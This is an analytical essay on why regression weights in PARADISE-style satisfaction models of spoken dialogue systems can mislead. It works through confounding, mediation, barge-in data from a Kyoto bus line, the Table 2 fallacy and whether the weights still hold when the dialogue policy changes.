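In the 2001 data, satisfaction was almost level for word error rates up to about 35%, a range that included about 80% of the calls, and fell after that. A regression line through all the calls would slope downwards and so predict some benefit from cutting the error rate from 25% to 15%, although ratings hardly changed in that range. Error rates below 35% could still affect satisfaction. If the callers with the fewest errors were also the most demanding, their harsher ratings could hide a real benefit from good recognition. The organizers randomly assigned people to systems but not to error rates, so the random assignment does not rule this out.

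These results are hard to reconcile with the large weight on recognition in the ELVIS equation. The survey may partly explain the discrepancy, because one of the nine answers summed to produce the ELVIS rating was about whether the system had understood the user. Regressing that sum on the recognition score therefore partly measures how people's opinion of the recognizer depends on its accuracy. Sanders and Le avoided summing responses to their five statements because some of the statements were not about satisfaction itself.

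### Accents, voices and noisy lines

Accent and dialect affect recognition regardless of how well the caller knows the system. Koenecke and colleagues (2020) tested five commercial recognizers on recorded interviews with Americans and found an average word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Those figures don't describe the recognizers of 2026, which are different products. Recognizers also tend to do worse with voices that are rare in their training data, such as those of young children. Koenecke and colleagues had no satisfaction ratings to compare with the error rates. Accent might affect satisfaction in another way if, for example, people who speak English as a second language also have trouble following a synthetic voice, but interview recordings don't provide evidence of this.

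Field data usually combine accent with noise. For Let's Go, a research system that gave bus times to the public in Pittsburgh, Raux and colleagues (2005) reported a word error rate of 17% with native speakers in the laboratory and 60% in real use. Many of the public callers were probably in noisier places than a laboratory. They also varied more in age, accent and experience, and they were trying to catch a bus. The 43-point difference therefore reflects more than noise, but it shows how much recognition can vary for reasons other than the dialogue policy.

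Noise can add errors even while the caller is silent. The word error rate counts inserted words, so a recognizer that turns background sound into words can have an error rate above 100%, as Sanders and Le point out.

Sanders and Le also report a puzzling result that may bear on whether noise affects satisfaction by a second route. One of the five survey statements, "I found it easy to understand what the system said," was apparently meant to test the synthetic voice. In 2001 each person used only one system, so Sanders and Le expected a given person's answer to stay about the same from call to call. Instead, the answers varied, and responses to two other statements, about how easy the task was and whether people knew what they could say, together accounted for over 46% of the variance. Sanders and Le concluded that people had not known how to interpret the statement, and left it out of their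 analysis.

A telephone line that was noisy on some days would produce the same pattern, because noise would make the prompts hard to follow and also cause recognition errors that made the task harder. The pattern could also arise if callers tended to mark everything down after a bad call. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by recording the noise level of each call and adding it to the regression.

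### A policy can raise the score by asking easier questions

A policy also affects the recognition score, because it determines which questions callers answer, and some answers are much easier to recognize than others. A higher score therefore does not always mean that the system is better at finding out what the caller wants.

The clearest figures come from a public telephone line in Kyoto that told callers how long they would wait for their bus. It asked them to confirm each detail they gave, with questions like "Leaving from Kyoto Station. Is that correct?" Komatani and Rudnicky (2009) analysed 27,519 utterances from this line in *Predicting Barge-in Utterance Errors by using Implicitly Supervised ASR Accuracy* (ASR is automatic speech recognition). They had a transcript of every utterance and counted a recognition result as correct only if it contained all the content words.

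| Answer | Utterances | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 9,301 | 9,055 | 97.4% |
| No | 2,295 | 2,006 | 87.4% |
| Anything else | 15,923 | 8,914 | 56.0% |
| All | 27,519 | 19,975 | 72.6% |

Komatani and Rudnicky print 57.9% in the third row, but their counts give 56.0%, the figure also reported in a later paper on the same data. They attribute the high accuracy of yes and no partly to how short those answers are and partly to help messages that told people to answer yes or no.

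Yes/no answers made up 42% of the utterances, and 95.4% of them were correct. Suppose a new policy asks more yes/no questions, so that they make up 60%, and the recognizer is exactly as accurate on each kind of answer as before. The average becomes

0.60 × 95.4% + 0.40 × 56.0% = 79.6%

The recognition score rises by seven points although the system is no better at recognizing bus stop names. If callers still had to give the same 15,923 other answers, the number of utterances would grow from 27,519 to about 39,800. Calls would be 45% longer and would still contain the same 7,009 errors in the answers that say where someone is going.

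The ELVIS equation would predict higher satisfaction after this change. If the score had a standard deviation of 20 points across calls, seven points would be 0.35 standard deviations. Multiplying that by the weight of 0.54 would give a predicted gain in satisfaction of 0.19. The equation has no term for call length, so nothing in it would offset the gain.

This mistake can happen without confounding. Even if the weight accurately estimated how much people like a system that hears them correctly, the prediction would still be wrong, because the score rose for a reason that does little for callers. Something similar may have happened in the first ELVIS experiment, where narrow questions raised the average recognition score but satisfaction did not differ significantly. Narrow questions tell people what to say, which helps the system recognize the information that matters, but some of the gain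 may have come from adding easy answers to the average.

A developer could avoid this by computing the score separately for each type of question, or by counting only answers that carry new information. It would be worse to rely on an estimate that depends directly on how often people say yes. Komatani and Rudnicky needed an estimate of each caller's recognition accuracy that the system could compute during the call, without a transcript. They used

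estimated accuracy = (2 × number of yes answers + number of no answers) / number of utterances

The estimate assumes that a "yes" shows the recognizer got two utterances right, the "yes" itself and the answer it confirms. It works well for its purpose, correlating at 0.806 with the accuracy calculated from transcripts. That correlation holds for a policy that asks for confirmation at a steady rate.

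In one call from the Kyoto line, the caller asks for route 205, and the system asks about route 100. The caller says no, stumbles over the name of a bus stop, repeats it clearly, and says yes when the system checks it. With one "no" and one "yes" in five utterances, the estimate is 3/5, or 60%. If the system then asked a needless question and the caller said yes again, the formula would give 5/6, or 83%.

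### What a barge-in can mean

The barge-in rate has a small negative weight, −0.09, in the ELVIS equation. A caller may talk over a prompt for several reasons, and these reasons imply different things about satisfaction.

Practised callers often know what a prompt is going to ask and answer without waiting. They save time and are probably more satisfied than most, so their barge-ins would give the measure a positive weight. Other callers interrupt because they are annoyed that the prompt is too long or that the system has got something wrong, and their barge-ins would make the weight negative. Sometimes the system mistakes traffic noise or a breath for speech and stops its prompt, even though the caller has not tried to interrupt. These false barge-ins would also make the weight negative, because noise spoils the call in other ways and the caller misses the rest of the prompt.

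Since some of these reasons raise the weight and others lower it, very different situations can produce the same weight. Suppose that each unit of barge-in rate itself lowers satisfaction by 0.3, that each unit of experience raises it by 0.5, and that callers whose barge-in rate is one unit higher have 0.4 units more experience on average. By the formula from the previous section, a regression without experience gives barge-ins a weight of −0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = −0.1. Now suppose instead that interruptions have no effect, but each unit of annoyance lowers satisfaction by 0.5 and callers whose barge-in rate is one unit higher are 0.2 units more annoyed. A regression without annoyance gives the same weight, −0.5 × 0.2 = −0.1.

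These numbers are invented, but either set is compatible with a weight like the one for ELVIS. Preventing interruptions would raise satisfaction by three times what the weight predicts if interruptions cause dissatisfaction, but would have no effect if they are only a symptom of annoyance.

A weight near zero can have the same explanation. When Sanders and Le modelled whether callers thought they had completed their task, the number of times the caller and the system spoke at once had almost no effect, and they dropped it from the model. Harmless and harmful interruptions could have cancelled out, or interruptions could have been too rare to matter, since just under 10% of the calls contained any.

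### Barge-ins on the Kyoto bus line

In Kyoto, 26% of the utterances (7,193) were barge-ins. The system followed the same policy on every call and prompted all callers to confirm what they had said, so different policies cannot explain why some callers barged in more often or were recognized more accurately than others.

In *Online Error Detection of Barge-In Utterances by Using Individual Users’ Utterance Histories*, Komatani and Okuno (2010) report that the recognizer got 82.2% of utterances right when the caller waited for the prompt to end, but only 45.6% when the caller interrupted it. Their data came from 671 callers. They treated each phone number as one person, which is reasonable because most were mobile numbers. They then grouped the barge-ins by how often the caller barged in.

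| Share of the caller's utterances that were barge-ins | Barge-ins | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.2 | 2,157 | 18.9% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 1,047 | 19.6% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2,482 | 64.5% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 1,453 | 73.3% |
| Over 0.8 | 54 | 3.7% |

Accuracy jumps between the second row and the third. Komatani and Okuno conclude that people who barged in often were doing it on purpose, while most barge-ins by other callers were accidents. Breathing, whispering and background noise, especially on mobile phones in crowded places, triggered some of these accidents. New users also did not know when to speak, and a hesitation in the middle of a sentence could make the system split it in two. The callers in the last row had such severe background noise that the recognizer got almost nothing right, and they gave up on the system.

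By this reading, about 55% of the barge-ins came from people who interrupted deliberately and about 45% from people who mostly did not mean to. A log that only counts barge-ins combines the two, so the average weight depends on the mix of callers. It could change sign if a phone line that started with mostly new users kept the ones who liked it.

A few callers may account for much of the jump. One caller made 2,838 utterances, more than a tenth of the data. If that person barged in on half of those utterances, they would account for 1,419 of the 2,482 barge-ins in the third row. Regular callers also found the line useful enough to keep using it, so the data probably contain few of the annoyed interruptions that would be common among people who call only once.

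The researchers wanted to predict which barge-ins the system should trust. In the first of these studies, *Predicting ASR errors by exploiting barge-in rate of individual users* (2008), Komatani, Kawahara and Okuno proposed using how often a caller had barged in before. This measure is available even when recognition is at its worst, because a system can detect an interruption without making out the words. They found that it predicted better when they used only a caller's recent utterances, because people change as they get used to the system.

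Komatani and Rudnicky added the caller's earlier recognition accuracy as an input and fitted a logistic regression to estimate the probability that the recognizer got a given barge-in right. The table shows how often the prediction was correct with each set of inputs. Predicting that every barge-in was an error would be correct 54.4% of the time.

| What the prediction used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
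| Caller's barge-in rate | 71.8% |
| Caller's past recognition accuracy, from transcripts | 72.7% |
| Both of these | 78.6% |
| Past recognition accuracy, from the yes/no estimate | 59.4% |
| Yes/no estimate and barge-in rate | 74.3% |

The barge-in rate, a measure of the caller's habits, predicts fairly well whether the recognizer will get an utterance right, though it contains no information about the utterance's sound or words. The rate also counts the current utterance, but recognition accuracy, which covers only earlier utterances, predicts about as well.

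The caller's history improved classification even when the system already had good information about the utterance. In the 2010 study, the recognizer's confidence score alone was enough to classify 90.8% of the barge-ins correctly. Adding the caller's barge-in rate and the yes/no estimate raised this to 92.2%, removing about 15% of the remaining errors.

These studies predicted recognition errors, so they establish only that recognition depends on who is calling. They do not identify which of the caller's traits is responsible, because the history attached to a phone number reflects the person's voice, accent, handset, usual calling locations and amount of practice all together. An analyst who wants to correct a regression weight can still add the caller's history to the regression, which would adjust for part of each trait's influence without separating them.

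Barge-in rate alone would be a poor measure of expertise because some of Kyoto's expert users rarely barged in, so the prediction improved when Komatani and Rudnicky combined it with past recognition accuracy. *Assessing User Expertise in Spoken Dialog System Interactions* (2017) looks for other signs of expertise in recordings from Let's Go, so that a system can offer novices help at the first sign of trouble and adjust how long the recognizer waits for them. An analyst could use the same kind of estimate in a satisfaction predictor, as long as it came from the person's earlier calls, because the number of barge-ins in the rated call depends on how long the policy's prompts are.

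## Task completion and task difficulty

People call a dialogue system to get something done, so completing the task should make them more satisfied. In the ELVIS equation, task completion has a weight of 0.27, half the weight of recognition. Both weights are hard to interpret because completion mediates the effect of recognition on satisfaction and also shares a cause with satisfaction, task difficulty. A system that mishears a caller is less likely to find the right train. Hard tasks fail more often than easy ones and are more tiresome even when they succeed.

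A task can be hard because the caller has several conditions to meet, the city they want sounds like another, or the train they want does not exist. A dialogue policy can help callers through a hard task, but it does not determine what they call about. In the TOOT experiment, satisfaction differed significantly between tasks.

Task difficulty also enters the satisfaction score directly. In *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework*, Hajdinjak and Mihelič list the survey question about how easy it was to find a message as a measure of "Task Ease". A hard task can lower the score on that question however well the system behaved.

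Hajdinjak and Mihelič also fitted equations to data from two experiments with a weather information system. In the first, with 76 users, a hidden human operator interpreted the speech and chose the replies. The strongest predictor of satisfaction was the number of "no data" replies, with a weight of −0.69. The system's source of forecasts was sparse, so this number depended partly on what users asked. In the second experiment, with 68 users, a program chose the replies and directed users towards available data. The number of "no data" replies was no longer a significant predictor, which Hajdinjak and Mihelič attribute to the program. The two groups of users may have differed in other ways, but if this explanation is right, the way a system chooses its replies can change how much a difficult request harms satisfaction.

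### What kappa corrects for

The only task complexity that kappa measures is how often the facts would match the answer key by chance. Walker and colleagues wrote that it takes account of the "inherent complexity of the task", but it doesn't adjust for other sources of difficulty. Their invented results for train system A illustrate this.

| Fact | Right | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
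| Departure city (one of four) | 78% | 26.5% | 0.70 |
| Morning or evening | 85% | 50% | 0.70 |

The system gets the time of day right more often, but guessing between two options would be right half the time. Kappa corrects for chance, so it is the same for both. This makes it useful for comparing systems whose tasks have different numbers of possible answers.

The same results show differences in difficulty that kappa does not correct for. System A gets the departure city right for 29 of the 30 callers leaving from Roma but only 16 of the 25 leaving from Torino. In five of the nine failures it records Trento instead. The chance term is a single number for the whole set of calls, so it does not adjust for the Torino callers' harder task. These callers have lower kappa on average and probably also longer calls with more repairs.

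Within a single regression, the correction often has no effect at all. If P(E) is the same for every call, kappa is a linear function of P(A), the share of facts that are right, and a z-score does not change when its input is rescaled linearly:

N(κ) = N(P(A))

In the table of sixteen invented callers, kappa values of 1, 0.46 and 0.19 correspond to four, two and one correct facts out of four. An analyst who entered 100%, 50% and 25% instead would get the same equation, including the weight of 0.40. Kappa's correction for chance can change the weights only if the regression combines tasks with different chance terms, and even then it adjusts only for guessing.

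### A worked example with a mediator

In another invented example, A is the recognition score, C is task completion and D is task difficulty, all again measured in standard deviations from the average. The log does not record difficulty, which is independent of recognition.

C = 0.5A − 0.6D + noise

S = 0.1A + 0.4C − 0.3D + noise

Recognition has a direct effect of 0.1 on satisfaction, perhaps because callers dislike repeating themselves. It also has an effect of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 through completion. Its total effect is therefore 0.3, so a better recognizer that raised the recognition score by one unit would raise satisfaction by 0.3.

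To see what a regression of S on A and C would find, the analyst needs three covariances:

Cov(A, C) = 0.5

Cov(A, S) = 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.3

Cov(C, S) = 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.63

With two standardized predictors, the weights are

w_A = (0.3 − 0.5 × 0.63) / (1 − 0.5²) = −0.02

w_C = (0.63 − 0.5 × 0.3) / (1 − 0.5²) = 0.64

The weight on completion is 0.64 instead of 0.4 because completed calls tended to involve easier tasks, which people also found more pleasant. The weight on recognition is −0.02 instead of 0.3.

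First, the regression compares calls with the same level of completion, so it leaves out the 0.2 that comes through completion. That alone would reduce the weight to 0.1.

Second, calls with the same completion differ in difficulty. Suppose two calls both succeed, but the system recognized one caller well and the other badly. The badly recognized caller probably had an easier task, since a hard one would likely have failed. Among calls with equal completion, each extra unit of recognition therefore goes with 0.4 units more difficulty. Each unit of difficulty directly lowers satisfaction by 0.3, so recognition's weight falls by another 0.12, from 0.1 to −0.02.

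The omitted-variable formula gives the same answer, but the confounding differs from that in the earlier example with experience. Experienced callers had better recognition scores in the log as a whole, whereas difficulty is unrelated to recognition until the regression holds completion fixed. Completion is a collider here, meaning a common effect of two causes, and adjusting for it can create a correlation between them.

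An analyst following PARADISE would probably drop recognition from this equation as insignificant, and a developer might conclude that a better recognizer was not worth buying. The equation still makes one correct prediction.

| Change | Predicted by the fitted equation | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition rises by 1, and completion rises by 0.5 as a result | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| Recognition rises by 1, completion unchanged | −0.02 | +0.10 |
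| Completion rises by 1, recognition unchanged | +0.64 | +0.40 |

The first prediction is correct because the errors in the two weights cancel. They cancel only if completion rises with recognition at the same rate as in the log and the developer enters both changes into the equation.

The errors do not cancel when the developer compares different kinds of improvement. Suppose that, instead of improving the recognizer, the developer could offer more help to callers who get stuck, which would raise completion by 0.6 without changing recognition. The equation predicts a gain of 0.38 from the extra help and 0.30 from the better recognizer. The actual gains would be 0.24 and 0.30, so the developer would choose the extra help even though the better recognizer would produce the larger gain.

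### The Table 2 fallacy

Medical researchers often make the same mistake, which Westreich and Greenland (2013) describe in *The Table 2 Fallacy*. The second table in an epidemiology paper often lists the coefficients from one regression, and readers tend to interpret every coefficient as the total effect of its variable.

Westreich and Greenland give the example of a study that tests whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke. The regression includes smoking and age because both might affect the risks of infection and stroke. If nothing else confounds the data, the coefficient on HIV is its total effect. The coefficient on smoking is only a direct effect, since it leaves out any strokes that smoking causes by making HIV infection more likely. The coefficient on age leaves out the effects that age has through smoking and HIV.

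They then add an unmeasured factor that affects both smoking and stroke. The coefficient on HIV is still correct, but the one on smoking is now confounded. The coefficient on age is also biased, even though the new factor is unrelated to age, because smoking is a common effect of both. In the dialogue example, recognition corresponds to age, completion to smoking, and task difficulty to the unmeasured factor.

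Recording difficulty would solve only part of the problem. A regression of S on A, C and D would recover the original equation's coefficients, 0.1, 0.4 and −0.3. All three would be valid causal effects, but only completion's 0.4 would be a total effect. Recognition's total effect would still be 0.3, and difficulty's would be −0.3 + 0.4 × (−0.6) = −0.54, because difficulty also lowers satisfaction by making calls fail.

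Westreich and Greenland suggest using separate regressions to estimate several total effects. *The Table 2 Fallacy*, a short guide on the causal diagram website DAGitty, states that usually at most one coefficient in a regression can be interpreted as a total effect. To estimate the total effect of recognition, an analyst should leave out completion and anything else that recognition affects, such as repairs and call length, but include confounders such as experience and line noise. In the worked example, regressing satisfaction on recognition alone gives the correct 0.3. To estimate the effect of completion, the analyst must include both recognition and difficulty.

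As in the example with experience, the regression that gives the wrong effect for recognition fits better. If satisfaction has a variance of 1, the regression on recognition alone has an R-squared of 0.09, while the regression on both recognition and completion has an R-squared of 0.40.

The 0.54 weight on recognition in the ELVIS equation comes from a regression that also includes completion, barge-ins and rejections. Leaving out experience probably makes this weight too large, while including completion probably makes it smaller than recognition's total effect. The log does not show which error is larger, so the total effect could be above or below 0.54.

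### Four levels of simulated recognition errors

An experiment can avoid some of these problems by setting the error rate directly. *Characterizing Task-Oriented Dialog using a Simulated ASR Channel* (Williams and Young, 2004) describes 144 conversations between two people. One, the "wizard", played the system, and the other played a visitor to an imaginary town with a task such as finding a hotel or planning a day out. A typist transcribed what the visitor said, and software added errors before the text appeared on the wizard's screen. The visitor, who believed a speech recognizer was listening, could hear the wizard's replies normally.

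| Error level | Wizards | Users | Conversations | Average WER per conversation | Completed within the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 6 | 24 | 0% | 83% |
| Low | 4 | 12 | 48 | 28% | 83% |
| Medium | 4 | 12 | 48 | 41% | 77% |
| High | 2 | 6 | 24 | 60% | 42% |

Because the software set the error level, neither the user's accent nor a noisy line could explain why one group had more errors than another. The fall in completion is therefore better evidence that recognition errors affect completion than a correlation in telephone logs would be. But Williams and Young do not describe assigning people to the levels at random. The highest error level had only six users and two wizards, who completed 10 of 24 conversations in time. If these people were slower than the others, or had harder tasks, that would account for some of the fall. Differences between the groups could also hide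 a small effect at the low error level, where the completion rate was the same as with no errors.

Williams and Young then used PARADISE to look for a suitable reward for a learning system. Their candidate predictors included WER, the number of turns, and the share of the wizard's turns that involved various kinds of misunderstanding. WER does not appear in any of the equations in their published table, which shows a selection of their results. They believe the share of turns on which the wizard unknowingly misunderstood the user replaced it. This measure is closer to the user's experience, since a skilled wizard can often work out what a garbled sentence means.

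Another possible explanation is that, as in the mediator example, recognition errors lowered satisfaction largely by making tasks fail. Since the regressions all had a measure of completion available, WER could then be missing from the equations even though it had a large total effect. WER also varied much less in the regressions for a single error level than across the whole experiment.

The predictors changed with the error level. Williams and Young measured task completion in several ways, including a grade for the accuracy and coverage of the information users obtained, and a hybrid of the accuracy grade and users' own opinion of whether they had completed the task. The table shows which predictors Williams and Young selected for a single question about overall satisfaction.

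| Error level | Using graded completion | Using hybrid completion |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Turns (−0.59) | Turns (−0.49), completion (0.40) |
| Medium | Turns on which the wizard could not guess the meaning (−0.62) | Completion (0.97) |
| High | Completion (0.98) | Completion (1.07) |

Williams and Young conclude that efficiency matters most when there are few errors and completion matters most when there are many. That may be true, but the weights could change even if people's priorities stayed the same, because a standardized weight depends on how much its measure varies. If completion were a yes-or-no measure with the rates above, its standard deviation would be 0.38 at the low level and 0.49 at the high level. The same benefit from completing a task would then produce a weight about 30% larger at the high level. Some of the remaining differences may be due to chance, because each regression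 used only 24 or 48 conversations, with four from each user.

In *Modelling User Satisfaction and Student Learning in a Spoken Dialogue Tutoring System*, Forbes-Riley and Litman (2006) could not use completion as a predictor because every student finished the physics course. For the 28 students who heard a recorded human voice, the regression selected the numbers of incorrect answers and essays, both of which partly reflect how hard the student found physics. In the two weather experiments, average kappa was 0.94 and 0.98, and Hajdinjak and Mihelič found it less significant than usual, which they attribute to having a human understand the speech. With almost every task successful, kappa would have been a weak predictor even if failure made people very unhappy.

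### Perceived and actual completion

The completion measure in the ELVIS equation is the caller's own answer to whether they completed the task. Williams and Young found that this kind of measure predicts satisfaction much better than an independent grade. Across all 144 conversations, perceived completion alone explained 52% of the variance in overall satisfaction, while graded completion and the number of turns together explained 24%. Walker and colleagues had also found perceived completion to be the better predictor.

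One reason is that people can react only to what they know. Williams and Young point out that their users could not check the information they received. A user given the wrong hotel could leave the experiment satisfied, whereas a real visitor would probably discover the mistake later. A satisfaction survey at the end of a call has the same weakness, because a caller given the wrong bus time may rate the call highly and then miss the bus.

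Williams and Young created their hybrid measure partly for this reason. It also allows for people who understood the task differently from the experimenters. Combined with the number of turns, it explained 41% of the variance in satisfaction, a figure between those for the other two measures.

Perceived completion may also predict satisfaction well because people report both in the same survey. Someone who enjoyed the conversation may be more generous on every question, which would raise the weight on perceived completion even if believing they had succeeded did not make people any happier. The problem is worse when researchers add the answers together. Williams and Young also tried a satisfaction score that summed all the survey answers, including the one about completion, so perceived completion was predicting a total that contained it. That equation, which also included unnoticed misunderstandings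 as a predictor, had an R-squared of 60%.

A developer who wants people to get correct information should therefore be cautious about choosing the completion measure with the better fit. A policy can raise perceived completion without raising actual completion, for instance by confirming false statements. The programmers who used GitHub Copilot to check a medical-records program were sometimes satisfied with wrong answers. Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues describe one case in which the requirement concerned procedures for creating passwords. Copilot instead cited a file for resetting passwords, and the participant strongly agreed with its answer.

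Feedback might bring perceived and actual success closer together. In *Exploring User Satisfaction in a Tutorial Dialogue System*, Dzikovska, Moore and colleagues (2011) compared two versions of a program that taught basic electronics through typed conversation. One told students which parts of their answers were right and gave hints about the rest. The other only stated the correct answer after each attempt. How much students learned correlated with their overall satisfaction at 0.38 in the version with feedback and at 0.18 (not significant) in the version without. The researchers suggest that students without feedback judged less accurately how well they were doing. The analysis included only 72 students, so the difference between the correlations could easily be due to chance.

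The same experiment contains unusually direct evidence of a shared cause. The program recorded how often it failed to interpret a student's answer. In the version without feedback, it stated the correct answer whether or not it had understood the student, so students never learned about these failures. The failures could therefore hardly have caused dislike of the tutor, yet students with more of them liked it less, with a correlation of −0.34. Dzikovska and colleagues think that some students used different terms from the tutor, which made their answers hard to interpret and the tutor seem less cooperative. Students who found the material difficult might also have written less clear answers and enjoyed the lesson less. In either case, improving the program's interpretation would not have made these students happier unless it also changed what the tutor said to them.

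### What user motivation could explain

Task difficulty can affect both completion and satisfaction, and so can how much a person wants to finish. In *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution*, Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues (2026) analysed a year of conversations with an assistant that guided Alexa users through recipes and home improvement projects. They kept about 30,000 conversations, of which just over 5,000 have a rating from 1 to 5.

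| Users | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Did not start a task | 3.05 |
| Started a task | 3.84 |
| Completed a task | 4.17 |

Of the 39 features Ferreira and colleagues tested, progress through the task had the strongest correlation with the rating, at 0.26. This is a Spearman correlation, which compares how the conversations rank on each measure. The researchers caution that such correlations may reflect things they did not measure, including motivation and how relevant the task was to the user.

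Someone who needs to cook dinner has more reason to reach the last step than someone trying out the assistant for fun, and may also be more grateful for its help. Only 56% of users selected a task, and the researchers think many were just exploring. If motivation alone explained the correlation between progress and ratings, that correlation would roughly equal motivation's correlation with progress multiplied by its correlation with ratings. Two correlations of 0.51 would produce the whole 0.26, while two of 0.3 would produce 0.09, about a third of it.

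Motivation could therefore explain a substantial part of the relationship. To explain all of it, motivation would need a stronger correlation with ratings than any of the 39 features had. This is possible, since the features come from logs that do not record why people used the assistant. But it seems more likely that progress also has its own effect on ratings.

Progress and ratings could be related for other reasons too. Satisfaction during the conversation could cause progress, since people who like the assistant may keep going. People who cannot find a suitable recipe never start one and may give a low rating. Better search results would help them, but persuading them to start an unsuitable recipe would not. Difficulty may also contribute. Task length affected whether people finished, and recipes received higher ratings than home improvement projects (4.01 against 3.72), although the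 researchers attribute this gap to better-edited recipes.

The researchers also asked three people to read 100 of the conversations and rate them from the user's point of view. The readers' ratings correlated at 0.70 with one another but only 0.24 with the users' own. Ferreira and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the readers' stricter standards. Users also knew what they had wanted and whether the food turned out well, and a reader could not reliably judge either from a transcript. Adding more features from the same transcripts to the regression would still leave out much of this information. Comparing the same person's conversations on different days would remove stable differences between people, but most users in these data appear only once.

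## Which weights stay valid when the dialogue policy changes

A weight can be right for one change to a system and wrong for another. In the example with task difficulty, a regression of satisfaction on recognition alone gave a weight of 0.3, which is exactly what a better recognizer would add to satisfaction. A developer could also raise the recognition score by asking more yes/no questions, as the Kyoto figures showed. The regression would predict the same gain of 0.3 per unit, but callers would notice little difference.

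Spirtes (2010), in *Introduction to Causal Inference*, describes one goal of many sciences as predicting what would happen if someone manipulated naturally occurring mechanisms from outside. Here the manipulation is a new policy. Let ΔM be the amount by which it moves the average of a measure M, and ΔS the resulting change in expected satisfaction. If M is the only measure in the equation, its weight w is valid for that policy when

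w = ΔS / ΔM

With several measures, the predictions have to add up to the actual change:

w₁ΔM₁ + w₂ΔM₂ + … = ΔS

In that case, a single weight is valid if it equals the change in satisfaction produced by each unit of change in its own measure. The sum can also be right by chance when the individual weights are wrong, as in the task difficulty example, where the errors in two weights cancelled for a better recognizer but not for extra help. To avoid relying on chance, a developer needs four conditions to hold.

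### The regression includes the common causes

Pearl's back-door criterion is a test of whether a regression includes the right variables to remove confounding. A back-door path from recognition to satisfaction is one that begins with an arrow pointing into recognition, such as recognition ← experience → satisfaction. A set of variables meets the criterion if it blocks every back-door path and contains nothing that recognition affects. With U standing for those variables, the effect of setting the score to a is

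E[S | do(A = a)] = Σ E[S | A = a, U = u] · P(U = u)

where the sum runs over the values of U. In words, the analyst finds the average satisfaction at score a for each kind of caller, then combines these averages in the proportions in which each kind occurs among all callers.

Suppose half of all callers are regulars and half are new, and half of all calls have good recognition.

| Recognition | New callers' rating | Regulars' rating | Regulars as a share of these calls | Average in the log | Adjusted average |
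|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 3.5 | 4.5 | 80% | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Poor | 3.2 | 4.2 | 20% | 3.4 | 3.7 |

In the log, satisfaction differs by 0.9 between good and poor recognition, but the effect of recognition is only 0.3. The adjustment works because the analyst knows which users are regulars. On a real phone line, the analyst would also have to adjust for line noise, and for accent if it affects satisfaction other than through recognition.

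If a common cause may be missing from the log, collecting more calls will not help, as the earlier pair of systems with identical logs showed. Spirtes and Scheines point out in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* that any correlation between two linearly related variables is compatible with any effect of one on the other.

### Every way of moving the measure has the same effect

Spirtes and Scheines mainly address a different problem. In their invented example, LDL cholesterol causes heart disease and HDL cholesterol prevents it, but researchers measure only total cholesterol.

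| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

A doctor who sets a patient's total cholesterol to medium may produce a 10% or 80% risk of heart disease, depending on which kind of cholesterol the treatment changes. With the proportions of high HDL and high LDL that Spirtes and Scheines assume, about 61% of people with a medium total have heart disease. That figure is an average over the two groups, and neither treatment would produce it. A randomized trial of one drug would not reveal the problem, because its results would not show that another drug could have the opposite effect.

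Hernán and Taubman (2008) made a similar argument about obesity. They held that no one can say definitively how much obesity shortens life without specifying how people would lose the weight, because diet and exercise also affect health in other ways.

Many measures in a dialogue log are totals or averages of this kind. Elapsed time includes prompts, silences, database searches, repairs and spoken results. If most long calls in the log have many repairs, elapsed time will have a negative weight. That weight predicts the same gain for any policy that saves ten seconds, whether it avoids a repair, which may please callers, or reads out fewer trains, which may annoy them.

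Walker, Rudnicky and colleagues (2002), in *DARPA Communicator Evaluation*, fitted an equation for user satisfaction to 1,242 calls made to the Communicator trip-planning systems in 2001. Task duration had a weight of −0.44, but the number of words in each system turn had a weight of +0.41, which suggests that the effect of a longer call depends on how the time is spent. A policy that raised both by one standard deviation would have almost no predicted effect on satisfaction. Callers may have liked fuller answers, or the systems may have spoken at length mostly when they had found a flight to describe. In the second case, making every prompt longer would not help.

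Spirtes and Scheines also describe a harmless case, in which heart disease depends only on total cholesterol, so every treatment that produces a given total has the same effect. The weight on elapsed time would be safe in this respect if callers cared only about how long the call took.

### Each path to satisfaction counts once

A new policy usually affects satisfaction through several measures, and it is easy to count one path twice. In the example with task difficulty, recognition had a direct effect of 0.1 on satisfaction and a total effect of 0.3, and completion had an effect of 0.4. A better recognizer raised recognition by 1 and completion by 0.5.

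| Calculation | Predicted gain |
|---|---|
| Total effect of recognition | 0.3 |
| Direct effect of recognition, plus completion (0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5) | 0.3 |
| Total effect of recognition, plus completion (0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Direct effect of recognition only | 0.1 |

The first two calculations are correct. The third counts the gain from completion twice, a mistake a developer could make by taking the recognition weight from one regression and the completion weight from another. The last leaves that gain out.

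A policy may also affect satisfaction through a factor that the equation omits. Engelbrecht and Möller (2007), in *Pragmatic Usage of Linear Regression Models for the Prediction of User Judgments*, analysed 197 calls to BoRIS, a German restaurant guide that experimenters ran in ten configurations. Ratings were much lower when the system used a synthetic voice instead of recordings of a person. If a developer introduced a new policy and a new voice together, none of the four terms in the ELVIS equation would capture the effect of the voice.

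### The relationship survives the change

The economist Trygve Haavelmo gave the example of a driver who records how a car's top speed depends on the throttle on a flat, dry road. The resulting formula is very reliable until the road or the engine changes. Haavelmo called a relationship autonomous to the extent that it survives changes elsewhere in the system. Robert Lucas applied a related idea to government policy in 1976. People act partly on what they expect the government to do, so coefficients estimated under one policy may not hold under another.

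When Spirtes and Scheines calculate the effect of a manipulation, they assume that every other variable still depends on its direct causes as it did before. Changing the dialogue policy can violate this assumption because the policy determines what a logged event is like for the caller. A rejection followed by "please repeat" is a different experience from one followed by useful advice, but both add one to the rejection count.

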